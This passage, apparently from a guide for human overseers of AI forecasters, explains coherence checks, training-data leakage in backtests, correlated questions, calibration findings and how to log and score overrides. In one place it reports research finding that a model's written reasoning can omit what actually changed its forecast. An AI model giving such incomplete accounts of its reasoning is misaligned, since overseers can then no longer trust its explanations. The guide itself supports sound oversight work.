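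Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into an automatic test. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against it. For example, if a bookmaker sells $1 tickets at 60 cents on an event and 60 cents on its opposite, they collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happens, and a forecaster who buys both loses 20 cents. The measure that they used for opposites is

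−2 × ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

where p is the forecast for the event and r the forecast for its opposite. It is zero when p and r add up to 1. Forecasts of 50 and 60 percent give 0.01, which they treated as a failure. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 by ten points but give 0.057, because a ten-point error matters more near the extremes.

They applied the tests to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions from prediction sites and others written from news articles. The table shows how strongly a forecaster's contradictions correlated with its Brier score, and how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters were less accurate.

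| Rule | Correlation with Brier score (site questions, news questions) | Failures by o1-mini (site, news) |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60, −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57, 0.13 | 56%, 53% |
| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely | 0.51, 0.21 | 27%, 18% |
| "A and B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 0.68, 0.54 | 24%, 23% |
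| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92, 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
| All ten rules together | 0.62, 0.49 | |

The rule about deadlines is a case of "A implies B", since a coup by 2030 is also a coup by 2035. How well forecasters followed this rule predicted their accuracy only weakly. How well they followed the rule about conditional chances predicted it best, perhaps because that rule is harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster who says 50 percent to everything passes the tests on opposites and rewording but fails this one, because if A has a 50 percent chance, and B has a 50 percent chance given A, the chance of both is 25 percent.

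These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and stronger models may be both more coherent and more accurate. The error rate on a general knowledge test was also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on site questions and 0.38 on news questions. Coherence also did not seem to cause accuracy. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their coherence on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. An overseer can use contradictions as a reason to distrust a forecast, but shouldn't take their absence as a sign that it is right.

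The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually show whether coherence predicts accuracy over several years.

### Leaked answers

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test an AI on past questions, but its training data may already contain the answers. A common way to check for this leak is to see whether the AI scores better on events from before its training data ends than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is misleading. They scored five leading models only on events after their training data ended, which none of them could have memorised. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model's information goes out of date after its training data ends, so its scores can fall over time even without a leak.

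Even a faint memory of the answer makes a model look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose the model would forecast 40 percent without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.36. If a vague memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the error falls to 0.09, a reduction three quarters as large as knowing the answer would give. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces the squared error by a fraction w(2 − w).

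Zhang and Stadie tested this by putting the outcomes of forecasting questions in a model's training text. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5, on text that included news-style documents about 988 questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. A single document with the answer improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

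They then looked for a sudden change in scores at the date when each commercial model's training data ends. They found a change of 0.078 (95 percent interval 0.057 to 0.124) for GPT-5.5 and no significant change for three other leading models. The size of such a change is only a rough guide to the leak's effect, since in the planted test it was about twice the true average effect. The tests that found no significant change could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. An overseer may be looking for differences of 0.01 between forecasters, so even an undetected leak could determine which forecaster scores better.

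*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes less obvious leaks. If someone in 2025 tests an AI on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the AI can work out that the answer is no, because if she were still alive, the question would stay open until 2026. Limiting a web search to old pages doesn't work reliably either, because websites update pages without changing the date. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain day doesn't help, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). The only simple protection is to record the AI's forecasts before the events happen.

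### Shared causes and rare events

The sample sizes above are correct only if each question is a separate test, and many aren't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to a large number of questions about 2025. An AI that had only guessed the winner would have looked very good or very bad on all of those questions, depending on whether its guess was right.

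If questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, the overseer needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 137 questions would then provide only as much information as 37 independent ones, and the overseer would need about 507. The conjecture study has the same problem, since five of the nine conjectures the model solved belonged to two linked groups. Its gap between 62 and 10 percent is too large to be explained by this grouping, but a smaller gap might have been.

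Probabilities for rare events are also hard to check because so few of the events occur. If an AI gives 1 percent to each of 100 possible coups and none happens, the true rate could be anything up to about 3 percent. The Brier score hardly helps, because forecasting 1 percent when the true rate is 3 percent worsens the average score by only 0.0004. An insurer who made the same error when covering an embassy would charge a third of the right price.

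A less useful forecaster can look better calibrated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each a 1 percent chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives five favourites 10 percent each and everyone else 0.5 percent. One of the favourites wins, so 20 percent of the events given a 10 percent chance happen, and the second forecaster looks badly calibrated. But the second has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. An overseer should look at both calibration and Brier scores, and score rare events separately so that ordinary questions don't dominate the score.

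### How well calibrated AI forecasts are now

Studies usually summarise calibration in a single figure, the expected calibration error. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains that researchers calculate it by sorting forecasts into bands, such as 70 to 80 percent, and averaging the gaps between the forecasts in each band and how often the events happened. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of about 6 percentage points by luck on 300 questions spread evenly over ten bands.

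In December 2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested five leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All five were overconfident, and the worst had about three times the calibration error of the best. Only one had a better Brier score than someone would get by always stating the base rate. Setting a model to reason for longer made its calibration worse, although it made Metaculus's bots more accurate. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a setting will affect calibration and accuracy in the same way.

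Newer studies find calibration errors that vary in both size and direction. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four leading AI agents on the tournament's 104 matches. They made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, report that models trained for forecasting can be accurate and still poorly calibrated. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes rare cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents were too cautious.

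Overconfidence therefore seems to be the more common fault, but not common enough to justify lowering every AI forecast by a fixed amount. The systems people use may also differ from the models inside them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities. An overseer who also adjusts for the underlying model's known overconfidence would be correcting for it a second time.

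### When to overrule the AI

Before an overseer has any record of an AI's past forecasts, the best reasons to overrule it are a fact it didn't have, like the supplier's bankruptcy in the earlier example, and evidence that it misread the question. A forecast far from the base rate is a reason to ask which reference class the AI used, but the AI may have good evidence for departing from the base rate. Its explanation may not settle whether it does, because Sarfati and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its forecast.

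An overseer who changes an AI's forecast should record both forecasts and the reason for the change before the outcome is known, so that both can be scored later. Suppose the overseer lowers a forecast from 70 percent to 40. If the event doesn't happen, the AI scores 0.49 and the overseer 0.16, where lower is better. If it does happen, the AI scores 0.09 and the overseer 0.36. The change improves the expected score only if the true probability is below 55 percent, halfway between the two forecasts.

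One result proves nothing, so the overseer has to score many changes together. Large ones are much easier to evaluate. If the events have a roughly even chance and the overseer's figures are exactly right, showing that the changes help takes about

7.84 / (size of change)²

questions, where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. That is about 87 questions for changes of 30 points, 196 for changes of 20 and more than 3,100 for changes of 5. Overseers who adjust every forecast by a few points will probably never find out whether they are helping.

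The log should include the reason for each override. Overrides based on new facts might improve forecasts while those based on general unease make them worse, and a single average would hide the difference. The log should also include forecasts that the overseer reviewed and left alone, to show whether the overseer is choosing the right ones to change. Reading the log can reveal bugs too. Metaculus reports that one bot maker lost about $500 in prize money because of a single unnoticed bug on a rare type of question.

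The overseer's forecasts should also be compared with the AI's recalibrated forecasts. If the AI is overconfident, a person who lowers all its high probabilities will beat its original forecasts, but a formula could make the same correction. Only forecasts more accurate than the recalibrated ones show that the overseer added knowledge of their own.

With enough past results, an overseer can also fit a formula for when to change a forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* tested such a formula with a language model that revised forecasts from another source. The formula set how much weight to give the language model's forecast on each question. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0732 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better), compared with 0.0757 for recalibrating the other source alone. The improvement is only about 3 percent, on 4,974 questions that the researchers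 used while developing the method. An overseer with a few dozen overrides can't fit such a formula, but can group the overrides by reason and stop making the kind that is repeatedly less accurate than the AI's forecasts.
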